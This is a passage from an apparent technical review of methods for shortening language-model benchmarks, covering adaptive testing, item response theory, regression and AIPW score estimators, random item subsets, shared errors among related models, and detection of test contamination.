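Adaptive testing used fewer items here but hardly improved the score estimates. On TruthfulQA, it estimated ability much more accurately than the random sample did, but it estimated the score slightly less accurately.

Adaptive testing also gives two models sets of items that overlap only partly, so comparing the models relies on the fitted curves to correct for the items they don't share.

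### Practical costs

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the previous answers, so the items must run in sequence. For long agent tasks, this delay may be a bigger problem than the cost of running them. If an agent takes ten minutes per task, 50 tasks in sequence take more than eight hours, while a fixed subset of 50 run in parallel takes ten minutes. Running the adaptive test in parallel batches of ten would cut it to 50 minutes, but most items would then be chosen using slightly outdated ability estimates.

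Adaptive results are also harder to audit. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that different test paths complicate comparison and reproduction, and they recommend keeping complete logs. If a model's answers vary between runs, one different early answer can change every item after it. To check a result, an outsider would need the order of the items, the answers, the item parameters in use at the time and any random seeds. For a fixed subset, the list of items and the answers are enough.

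Another problem is that the algorithm repeatedly selects the same few highly informative items. In Hofmann and colleagues' method, every test begins with the same item. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could optimize their models for these predictable items. A leaked item also distorts scores more in a ten-item test than in a benchmark of thousands.

Designers of human exams have long worked on this problem, which they call exposure control, and *S2A3* (2026) is a recent proposal for high-stakes adaptive tests. Li and colleagues use a simple form of exposure control, drawing each item at random from the five most informative ones. No item appeared in more than 12% of tests, and two tests typically shared 11% to 23% of their items. The drawback is a slightly less informative item at each step.

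The most serious weakness of adaptive testing is that it depends entirely on the item parameters. Like any method that picks the items that look best, it favours items whose discriminations are overestimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by dividing their models into two halves and fitting a 2PL to each. The 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

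If every item's true discrimination is only 68% of its estimate, the true standard error is at least about 1.5 times the reported one, so a test that stops at a set precision will stop too soon.

Adaptive testing has another limitation with very strong target models. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model passed all get roughly the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than any in the calibration set soon reaches those items, and the algorithm then cannot distinguish hard items from nearly impossible ones.

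## Whether chosen items beat random ones

A method for shortening a benchmark has to choose which items to run and how to estimate the full score from the answers. tinyBenchmarks differs from averaging a random sample in both choices, so either could explain a better result. Newer studies that vary them separately suggest that accurate scores depend mostly on how the full score is estimated, while accurate rankings depend mostly on which items are run. The benefits of both can disappear when the target model is stronger than the calibration models.

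### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with between 277 and 50,000 items. They had full results from 83 to 448 models on each benchmark. Most test language models, but one is ImageNet, where the models classify photographs. In the main setting, each target model answered only 50 items.

In one experiment, they picked three quarters of the models at random for calibration and used the rest as targets. They call this interpolation, because the targets resemble the calibration models. A simple method did very well here. It draws 50 items at random and fits a ridge regression,

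estimated score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀,

where each x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weights are those that best reproduce the calibration models' full scores, with a penalty on large weights because there may be only 62 models to fit them to. If the 50 items happen to be too easy, the calibration models do better on them than on the full benchmark, and the regression corrects for the difference. A plain average can't.

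Averaged over the benchmarks, this regression cut the error of the plain random mean by 37%. The best method built on item response theory, gp-IRT, cut it by 30%. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the one that worked best in cross-validation cut it by 42%.

| Items and estimate | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
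|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random, ridge regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Clusters of similar items, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random, AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

*Mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the 19 benchmarks. The text below explains AIPW and the stronger models.*

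Item response theory does better with longer subsets. With 200 items, p-IRT had the lowest error of all 11 methods on similar models, likely because it estimates only an ability for each new model, while the regression must fit 200 weights, often to far fewer calibration models. But the regression is much faster to fit. On ImageNet it took 0.02 seconds, while gp-IRT took 29 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample with twice as many items. Their averages don't quite support this, since the regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points and a random sample of 100 had 3.3. Still, an evaluator who can double the size of a random sample gets most of the same benefit without any calibration models.

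### When the target is stronger

New models often outperform all earlier ones, so Zhang and colleagues also tested extrapolation to stronger models. They calibrated on the weakest half of the models and used the best 30% as targets. The plain random mean was as accurate as before, because it doesn't use calibration models. The regression's error rose from 2.9 points to 13.6, and running 200 items barely reduced it.

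An invented example shows how a regression can fail this badly. Suppose the calibration models' full scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and subset scores have a standard error of 5 points. The line that best predicts full scores from subset scores has a slope of 6²/(6² + 5²), or 0.59. If a new model gets 75% on the subset, its estimated full score is 40 + 0.59 × 35, or about 61%. Shrinking the score makes sense for a model from the same group as the calibration models, because an unusually high subset score would be partly luck. But if the new model's full score really is 75%, the estimate is 14 points too low.

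The two item response methods were affected much less, although both did slightly worse than the random mean. Their ability scale has no upper limit, so they can place a strong model above all the calibration models. gp-IRT also gives some weight to the observed answers.

Only one method had a lower average error than the random mean in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a statistical technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts from a random sample and fits a separate regression for each target model, which predicts the target's answer to an item from the calibration models' answers to the same item. The items that the target has answered serve as training data, and the regression then makes a prediction for every item in the benchmark. Their formula simplifies to

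AIPW score = x̄ + (ḡ_all − ḡ_run),

where x̄ is the target's accuracy on the sample, ḡ_all is the average prediction over all items, and ḡ_run is the average prediction over the items in the sample.

Suppose a model gets 70% on its sample, and the predictions average 70% on the sample and 66% on the whole benchmark. The sample seems to be 4 points easier than the whole benchmark, so subtracting 4 points from the model's score gives an estimate of 66%. If every prediction were 20 points too low, the two averages would be 50% and 46%, and the estimate would still be 66%. AIPW still works under extrapolation because it uses the predictions only to judge how hard the sample is, and takes the model's overall level from the model's own answers.

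If the sample is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW can reduce the variance of the random mean by a fraction of up to ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the standard error by about 29%, and one of 0.5 by 13%. The measured reductions in error were 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. For the stronger models, AIPW still beat the random mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, the reductions fell to 12% for similar models and 2% for stronger ones.

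### Similarity between models

To test whether these methods depend on the target resembling the calibration models, Zhang and colleagues measured how often two models succeed and fail on the same items, beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models at 70% accuracy would agree on 58% of items by chance. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Each target's overall similarity is its average similarity to all the calibration models.

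Targets less similar to the other models tended to have larger errors under almost every method except the random mean. This included AIPW, whose regression has little useful information if the target fails on different items from the others. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate on average than the random mean with 100, but the random mean was better for the least similar models. A low average error can therefore hide poor estimates for the most unusual models, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to measure.

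### Selecting items for the regression

The title of Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, states their view of the whole problem. They keep the regression but choose its items with a standard algorithm called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It relies on mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The algorithm starts with the item that is most informative about the calibration models' full scores. At each later step it adds the item with the highest ratio

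I(item, full score) / average I(item, items already chosen).

The denominator penalizes near-duplicates, which a filter on item-rest correlation would favour. Selecting by relevance alone gave worse results.

They use kernel ridge regression for the estimate, which also gives weight to pairs of items. Passing two particular items may be more informative about a model than the two passes considered separately. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, far more than the number of calibration models, so the penalty on large weights is essential.

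They compared methods on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, using 15, 30 or 50 calibration models spread across the range of scores. With 30 or 50, mRMR and kernel regression gave the lowest errors and the best rankings. With 15, there were too few answers to identify the informative items, and gp-IRT had the lowest errors. It chooses items across the whole range of difficulty, so a few bad choices affect its estimates less. Its rankings were less impressive because its estimates varied more from one set of calibration models to another. gp-IRT also tended to work best with one ability dimension rather than five or ten, which supports Kipnis and colleagues' doubts about fitting many dimensions to few models.

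mRMR was also more likely than the other competitive methods to pick the same items when the calibration models changed. This is reassuring, because a selection that changes completely with each new set of models probably reflects luck. But it mostly picks items of medium difficulty for the calibration models, and a much stronger model may pass nearly all of them. Bowyer and colleagues themselves advise against using their subsets on models far outside the calibration range.

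Their appendix shows how much this matters, with the same kind of test on stronger models and another that leaves all the models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama, out of calibration.

| Items and estimate | Similar models: error | Similar models: tau | Stronger models: error | Stronger models: tau | New family: error | New family: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel regression | 1.5 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
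| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel regression | 1.9 | 0.80 | 10.4 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| Random, plain average | 2.8 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 0.76 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| Random, AIPW | 2.4 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 0.73 |

*Mean absolute error in percentage points and Kendall's tau, with 30 calibration models and 10% of the items. The new-family columns cover six benchmarks and the others seven.*

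A new model family did little harm, but on stronger models the mRMR estimates were worse than the plain random average. Their tau of 0.51 means that almost a quarter of the pairs of models were in the wrong order, compared with about an eighth for the random average. Calibrating on the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest 50% lowered the mRMR error only from 10.5 points to 7.6. AIPW did best on the stronger models, but its lead over the random average was within the margin of error.

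mRMR's advantage is also less clear when scores aren't simply right or wrong. For summaries scored on a continuous scale, mRMR didn't consistently beat the best of 10,000 random subsets. For programming problems, Bowyer and colleagues chose items using the chance that one attempt succeeds, then predicted the chance that at least one of several attempts does. Extra attempts make every problem easier, so different problems become medium difficulty. Clustering the items and fitting a regression worked best with 10% or 15% of the items.

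### Separating the items from the estimate

These two studies make it possible to change one decision while holding the other fixed.

| Items | Score error, average | Score error, regression | Tau, average | Tau, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.8 | 2.9 | – | – |
| Clusters of similar items | 4.9 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | – | 2.7 | 0.760 | 0.779 |
| mRMR | – | – | 0.825 | 0.822 |

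*The score errors are Zhang and colleagues' results with 50 items and similar models. The tau values are Bowyer and colleagues' results with 10% of the items, 30 calibration models and kernel regression.*

Replacing the average with a regression reduced score error by 1.9 points. Searching through 10,000 subsets reduced it by another 0.2, and clustering did not reduce it. For rankings, switching to the mRMR items raised tau by 0.065 under the plain average, while the regression raised it by 0.019 on one set of items and did not raise it on the other.

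The difference arises because raw accuracy on informative items is biased but still ranks models well, so the regression is needed only to correct the score.

Choosing items can still improve score estimates when the estimation method is good. In Bowyer and colleagues' main setting, mRMR and the best random subset both used kernel regression, and mRMR's error was 17% lower. But selection matters less than the estimation method, and doing it well requires enough calibration models.

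### How many random items are enough

*MINCE* picks items at random and determines only how many to run. For each candidate size, it draws 10,000 random subsets and records each one's largest error across seven calibration models. It then takes the 95th percentile of these errors and stops increasing the size once another step would lower that percentile by less than one point. This gave 1,500 of MMLU's 14,042 items, 400 of GSM8K's 1,319 and 250 of the 541 in IFEval, a test of following instructions. The steps were 500, 100 and 50 items, respectively, so the chosen size depends partly on an arbitrary step size.

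At these sizes, simple random draws, draws balanced by category and draws from clusters based on the questions' text had almost the same error. On MMLU, all three averaged 0.85 points over 100 draws. The formula for a random sample, which needs no calibration models, predicts about 0.9 points for 1,500 items at 70% accuracy. This also explains why *MINCE* chose the same sizes for MMLU and GSM8K when it used only three of the seven calibration models.

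*MINCE* reports an error on MMLU 12 times lower than that of tinyBenchmarks (0.44 points against 5.26), but the comparison isn't fair because *MINCE* ran 15 times as many items. The 0.44 also comes from one lucky draw and is about half the average error over 100 draws.

The figure for tinyBenchmarks is still worrying. At 70% accuracy, a random sample of 100 items would be off by about 3.7 points on average, so the curated items did worse on these seven models than random ones should. Seven models are too few to show that the curated items are worse in general, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same items and their errors could all be in the same direction. But the gap could be real, because Polo and colleagues chose those 100 items using models from January 2024 or earlier, and several of the models in this test are newer.

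### Why a random draw sometimes goes badly wrong

In Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, the explanation for bad random draws is the similarity between models. If a sample contains too many easy items, nearly every model's score will be too high. Let SE be the standard error of one model's score, m the number of models and ρ the average correlation between their answers. The shift that the models share then has a standard deviation of

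s = SE × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Adding models shrinks the second term toward zero but does not reduce the first. If the models' errors were unrelated, the average error over many models would be nearly the same for every draw. When the errors are correlated, most draws are better than average and a few are much worse.

Suppose 100 models each have 70% accuracy and agree with each other on 80% of items. Because their accuracies are equal, ρ is the same as Zhang and colleagues' similarity, which is 0.52 here. On random samples of 100 items, the average error across all draws is 3.7 points. In a single draw, the models' average error is most often about 2.7 points, but it exceeds 5 points in at least 13% of draws.

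The same correlation lets an evaluator correct the problem by subtracting the shared shift, if it can be estimated from the calibration models. In this example, that would reduce the standard error by 31%, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues' regression achieved with similar models. The shift also doesn't change the order of the models, so a draw of items that gives inaccurate scores can still rank the models well.

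Ling and colleagues propose a method called BestRand that tries to avoid bad draws in advance:

1. Draw a random pool four times the size of the final subset, and run five "probe" models on it.
2. Draw 128 candidate subsets at random from the pool.
3. Keep the candidate on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool.
4. Run every target model on that subset and report its plain accuracy.

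BestRand balances the sample before the target answers it, while AIPW corrects for an unbalanced sample afterwards. Both estimate the target's overall level from its own answers, so neither has the regression's problem with stronger models.

| Method | Text | Multimodal | Agent | Stronger models | New families | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
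| tinyBenchmarks | 3.7 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| ZipBench, which clusters items | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| BestRand | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

*Mean absolute error in percentage points. The text, multimodal and agent columns cover 70 benchmarks and average over subsets of 2% to 50% of the items. The other columns describe target models that differ from the calibration models.*

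BestRand had the lowest average error in every column, and it reduced the chance of an unusually bad result more than it reduced the average error. But the comparison favored BestRand because every method had only five calibration models. When Ling and colleagues supplied hundreds or thousands, the methods that learn from past results improved, and BestRand performed about as well as the best of them.

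The gain may also be too small to justify running the probe models. On text benchmarks, BestRand with 20% of the items had an error of 1.73 points, compared with 2.11 for random items. By the formula for random samples, random selection would need about 27% of the items to reach 1.73 points, so BestRand saves about 7% of a full run for each target model. The five probe models each run 80% of the benchmark, or four full runs in total. If the evaluator has to pay for those runs, and all models cost the same to run, BestRand breaks even after roughly 55 target models. If the probe results already exist, BestRand requires no extra runs.

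### A large win for item response theory

The most striking result in favour of item response theory comes from *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath's 2026 course project at Stanford. It fitted a 2PL to six benchmarks with 42 to 91 models each, compared five ways of choosing items, and ranked the models by their accuracy on the chosen items.

| Items chosen by | MMLU, 5% of items | MMLU, 20% of items | BBQ, 5% of items | BBQ, 20% of items |
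|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Random draw, balanced by difficulty | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Even coverage of difficulty | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Fisher information at θ = 0 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

*Spearman correlation with the full-benchmark ranking.*

On a 565-item version of MMLU, 28 items reproduced the ranking of 91 models at 0.96, which is impressive for a test with only 29 possible scores. No method worked well on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Ramprasath attributes this to BBQ's items measuring several kinds of bias instead of one ability.

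The protocol doesn't mention holding any models back, so the items were apparently chosen using the same models whose ranking they then had to reproduce. Some estimated discriminations were above 100. At a discrimination of 100, a model's chance of answering correctly would rise from 1% to 99% within a tenth of a unit of ability, which is hardly believable for a real question. Such estimates typically come from items that happen to split the calibration models perfectly. These items will help to rank those models but may not split another 91 models as cleanly.

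This also affects Ramprasath's explanation of which benchmarks are easy to shorten. Across the six benchmarks, the more discrimination was concentrated in a few items, the smaller the share of items needed to recover the ranking (correlation −0.94). But a few greatly inflated estimates would also make discrimination look concentrated.

Still, chosen items can beat random ones on models that weren't used to select them. Bowyer and colleagues' mRMR items beat random items at ranking such models, and Spagliardi and colleagues' greedy selection beat random selection on some safety benchmarks. Ramprasath is probably right that chosen items do better, but probably overstates the gain.

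### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the number of calibration models. With at least 62, Zhang and colleagues found that gp-IRT, the method introduced in tinyBenchmarks, had 30% less error than random sampling. With only five calibration models, Ling and colleagues found tinyBenchmarks slightly worse than random sampling. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* used 12 calibration models and found that random items usually ranked the models better than items chosen for their information. These results are compatible, because a method can't identify good items from only a few answers to each.

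The spread of the calibration models' scores matters as well. In the invented example above, the regression's slope was only 0.59 because those scores were so similar. If they had averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the slope would have been 0.90, and the estimate for the model at 75% would have been 72.5%. Bowyer and colleagues chose calibration models from across the range of scores, which probably helped their regression on similar targets. Adding hundreds of weak models wouldn't have the same effect.

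Subset size explains why some studies find large gains from choosing items and others find none. A better choice of items can only remove error that a random sample would have had. In Ramprasath's results on MMLU, the advantage of Fisher information over random items shrank from 0.18 to 0.06 as the subset grew from 28 items to 113. At the 1,500 items that *MINCE* uses, a random sample is already accurate to within a point. Subset sizes given as percentages can mislead, since 10% of the items is 54 on IFEval and about 1,200 on MMLU-Pro.

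Studies also differ in what the subset is meant to preserve. Ramprasath measured only rankings, where well-chosen items help most. Zhang and colleagues and Ling and colleagues mainly measured score error, where the estimation method matters more and an error that shifts every model's score equally counts in full. A developer comparing variants of one model, with plenty of past results from similar models, has good reason to choose items carefully. Someone scoring a new model that may be the strongest yet should draw items at random and, if past results are available, apply AIPW.

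## Models that share training data

Adding calibration models improves the item estimates only if the models provide new information. Many provide little because they are fine-tuned from the same base model, trained on another model's outputs, or trained by different companies on much the same web text. Such models tend to make the same mistakes, so item estimates based on them are less precise than they appear. Shared training data can also include the benchmark's own items, and this contamination biases the estimates.

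### How much relatives count

Hofmann and colleagues assume local independence when they fit the 2PL, so the likelihood is a product over all models and items. Related models can violate this assumption. If a base model never learned some fact, all of its fine-tuned versions may fail an item that you would expect them to pass given their abilities.

The residual of an answer is x − P, the result minus the predicted probability of passing. Suppose the residuals on an item correlate at ρ between two models in the same family and at zero between families. With n models in families of m, the variance of an average over the models is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated models. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to prompts written from the same template, but the arithmetic is the same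 for models. Dividing by it gives the effective number of models:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, 100 models in 20 families of five provide as much information as 100/3, or about 33, independent models. For the item with a = 1 and b = 0 used earlier, the standard error of the difficulty rises from 0.22 to 0.38. The discrimination estimate loses just as much precision if the models in each family have similar abilities. It loses less if each family ranges from weak to strong, because a mistake shared by the whole family then shifts the item's curve more than it tilts it.

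Adding more models from the same families barely helps, because n_eff approaches the number of families divided by ρ as the families grow. These 20 families can therefore never count as more than 40 models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. If ρ were 0.5 within those 50 groups, the 1,000 models would count as at most 95.

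Paquin and Jain consider this redundancy harmless for the item parameters, and item difficulties estimated from two random halves of their models correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts related models in both halves, so the halves share the same families' mistakes. Keeping each family within one half would be a stricter test.

A large family can also make an item look discriminating when it isn't. Suppose 48 calibration models include ten fine-tuned versions of one strong base model. On the other items, these ten average 75 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the remaining 38 models average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. All ten relatives pass a certain item, as do half of the other models, whose results on it are unrelated to ability. The item-rest correlation is 0.23, above a cutoff of 0.2, but it drops to 0.04 if the family counts as one model. If all ten relatives had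 failed the item and were counted separately, the correlation would have been −0.23, which would suggest a wrong answer key.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% that random wrong answers would have produced. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong answers.

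Model family explained only part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither.

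These figures overstate the problem for item response theory. If every model chooses the same wrong option, the item gets a higher difficulty. Only the agreement that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty reduces the effective number of models. An evaluator can estimate this remaining agreement by fitting the item response model, computing the residuals and comparing their correlation within and between model families.

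Other studies have to be read with the same caution:

- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that right-or-wrong results from 15 leading models correlated at 0.38 on MMLU-Pro and 0.46 on a mix of easier questions. All 15 failed 3.3% of the easier questions, about 30 times the share that a simple statistical model predicted from the 0.46. The gap remained with only one model per provider, so common ancestry within a company can't explain it. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.
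- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, which creates a correlation by itself. If half the events happened, two sets of unrelated, uninformative forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have errors that correlate at 0.80.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. On its main data set, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between different models. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, although 15 models provide few such pairs.

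Shared mistakes also make errors in an answer key harder to find. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The key can therefore be right even when most models agree on another answer.

### Thinning and weighting the calibration set

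The easiest remedy is to drop near-duplicates, but model names don't always reveal them. On HELM, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT had identical answer frequencies on each of the 214 items they both answered, so the panel of 20 models effectively had 19 distinct models. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of duplication than matching total scores, because two unrelated models can easily have the same total.

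For related models that differ more, an evaluator can multiply each model's log-likelihood by 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) when fitting the items. In the example with families of five, each model gets a weight of one third. Exact copies have ρ = 1, so five of them count as one model. This weighting keeps a popular base model from dominating the item estimates, but it doesn't make the set of models more varied.

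The third remedy is to choose items using results from some model families and test them on others. This can detect items that only show which family a model belongs to, such as the one in the example above, but not mistakes that all the families share because they trained on the same websites.

### What a leaked item does to its curve

Suppose a model that saw an item in training recalls the answer with probability r, and otherwise has its normal chance P of passing. Its new chance is

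P_leaked = r + (1 − r)P.

In the invented example below, the item has a = 1 and b = 1, and r is 0.6. The models are split equally among the four abilities. The last two columns give the 2PL curve that best fits the pass rates, assuming the abilities come from other, clean items.

| Who saw the item | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | Fitted a | Fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No models | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
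| All models | 65% | 71% | 80% | 89% | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| Only strong models (θ = 1 and 2) | 12% | 27% | 80% | 89% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| One weak family (all models at θ = −1) | 65% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| One mixed family (a quarter of the models at each ability) | 25% | 38% | 58% | 77% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If every model was trained on the item, it looks easy and discriminates poorly, so a filter would probably remove it. The formula for P_leaked is then the same as the 3PL with a guessing level of r, so Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high guessing levels as a warning of contamination. But a question whose wording gives away the answer would produce the same curve, and they didn't test the idea on items known to have leaked.

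If only strong models were trained on the item, its discrimination rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and its peak information from 0.25 to about 0.62. A method that selects informative items would therefore be more likely to choose it. This case is realistic because newer models tend to be stronger and are more likely to have been trained on the benchmark.

Item selection can then concentrate leaked items in the subset. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items leaked to strong models, and a 100-item subset keeps all 20. If each leak raises an exposed model's chance of passing that item by 30 percentage points at θ = 1, the leaks inflate the model's score by 0.6 points on the full benchmark and by 6 points on the subset. A new model at θ = 2 that never saw the leaked items passes each one 73% of the time, but the fitted curve predicts 92%, so the model's estimated ability will be too low.

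When only one model family trained on the item, the effect depends on that family's ability. If the family is weak, the leak reduces the item's discrimination to nearly zero. If its models vary in ability, the overall curve changes only a little, so an evaluator has to compare them with other models of the same ability to detect the leak.

### Comparing models of equal ability

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is easier for one group of models than for another group of equal ability. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard check for it, first sorts the models into ability levels. At level k, let A_k and B_k be the numbers of models in the first group that pass and fail the item, C_k and D_k the same numbers for the second group, and N_k the total. The test combines the levels into one odds ratio:

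odds ratio = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k).

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 16 of 20 models in one family pass an item, but 10 of 20 other models at the same level do, the odds ratio at that level is 4.

Paquin and Jain ran this test on MMLU, with 319 Llama models as the comparison group. It flagged 30% of the items for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Leaks are unlikely to explain so many. The test matched models on a single ability, so a family that is relatively good at science will seem to have an unfair advantage on science items. Flags were indeed about 7 points more common among science, technology and mathematics items than among others. Having so many flagged items also makes the ability estimates used for matching doubtful. The usual remedy is to remove the flagged items, estimate ability again and repeat the test.

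Answer formats can cause DIF too. Luo and colleagues found that 250 navigation questions split into two clusters according to which models did well on them, one where the right answer was "yes" and one where it was "no". On four benchmarks, such patterns were stronger when models picked an option's letter than when the evaluator scored the option's full text.

Most developers also have too few models to test separately. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, only OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11) had enough for a comparison on HarmBench. Sorting 11 models into several ability levels leaves only two or three at each.

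A person-fit statistic can look for odd answers from a single model instead. A common one compares the log-likelihood ℓ of the model's answers with the value expected at its estimated ability:

l_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / √(variance of ℓ).

Strongly negative values of l_z indicate an unlikely response pattern. For example, a Rasch test might have 20 easy items with b = −2 and 20 hard ones with b = 2. One model passes 18 easy and two hard items, and another passes 12 easy and eight hard ones. Both get 20 right, so their estimated ability θ is 0, but l_z is about 0.4 for the first and −5.5 for the second. The second model may have memorized some hard items, or it may have unusual strengths. If leaks raised its results on all items roughly as greater ability would, its estimated θ would rise and l_z would look normal.

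### When no models or items are clean

All these tests need an uncontaminated baseline. One approach is to compare models that predate a benchmark's release with later ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with Zhou and colleagues' data, but for nine of the 11 benchmarks the data included no model old enough to be uncontaminated. Data on 69 models from HELM didn't help, because the few uncontaminated models were all old and weak. On GSM8K, the sign of the estimated effect of exposure depended on the method of averaging over items.

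Xiao and Cheng then compared each item with a paraphrase of it. A model that memorized the published wording should do better on the original, while a model that has the skill should do equally well on both. But paraphrasing can also change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, clean models did about 21 points better on the original items, so they subtracted a clean model's gap from each result.

The method was tested on versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. Standard leakage produced an average gap of 19 points, while two models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate training questions showed no gap. The method did not detect models trained on paraphrased test items, but a comparison with newly written questions did.

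Among 47 public models on four benchmarks, rankings on the original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an unusual advantage on the original items over both the paraphrases and the new questions. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's on GSM8K, where its gap between original and paraphrased items was 16 points larger than the typical model's.

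That is good evidence that contamination hadn't substantially reordered these rankings. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and their wide range of ability makes a high rank correlation easier to get. The method also can't measure score inflation that all the models share. The result is for large sets of items, not for subsets chosen by discrimination.

A short test is also a poor place to look for leaks. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, studied detectors that give each item a score, such as how predictable its text is to the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting contamination with a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of exposed items must be at least about

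2.49 / (e√n),

where n is the number of items and e is the gap between the average detector scores of seen and clean items, in standard deviations. With e = 0.5, that is 4% of the items on the whole of MMLU but 50% on a 100-item subset. The formula is only a rough guide, since the small item budgets it gave failed in all nine settings that passed the researchers' validity checks. Estimating e also requires matched sets of seen and clean items. An evaluator should therefore look for contamination on the full benchmark before shortening it, and shouldn't treat a negative result on the subset as reassuring.

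### Giving every model the same preparation

Models can also differ in how much they were trained on a type of task, even if none of them were trained on the test items. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) try to equalize this training by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training set before testing it. They did this for 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each model for five rounds at three learning rates and used a separate validation set to choose which version to keep.

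The rankings on different benchmarks became much more alike. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. The first principal component, which gives each model a single number, explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. The study compared scores on whole benchmarks, not individual items. If items follow the same pattern, a single ability scale should fit prepared models better.

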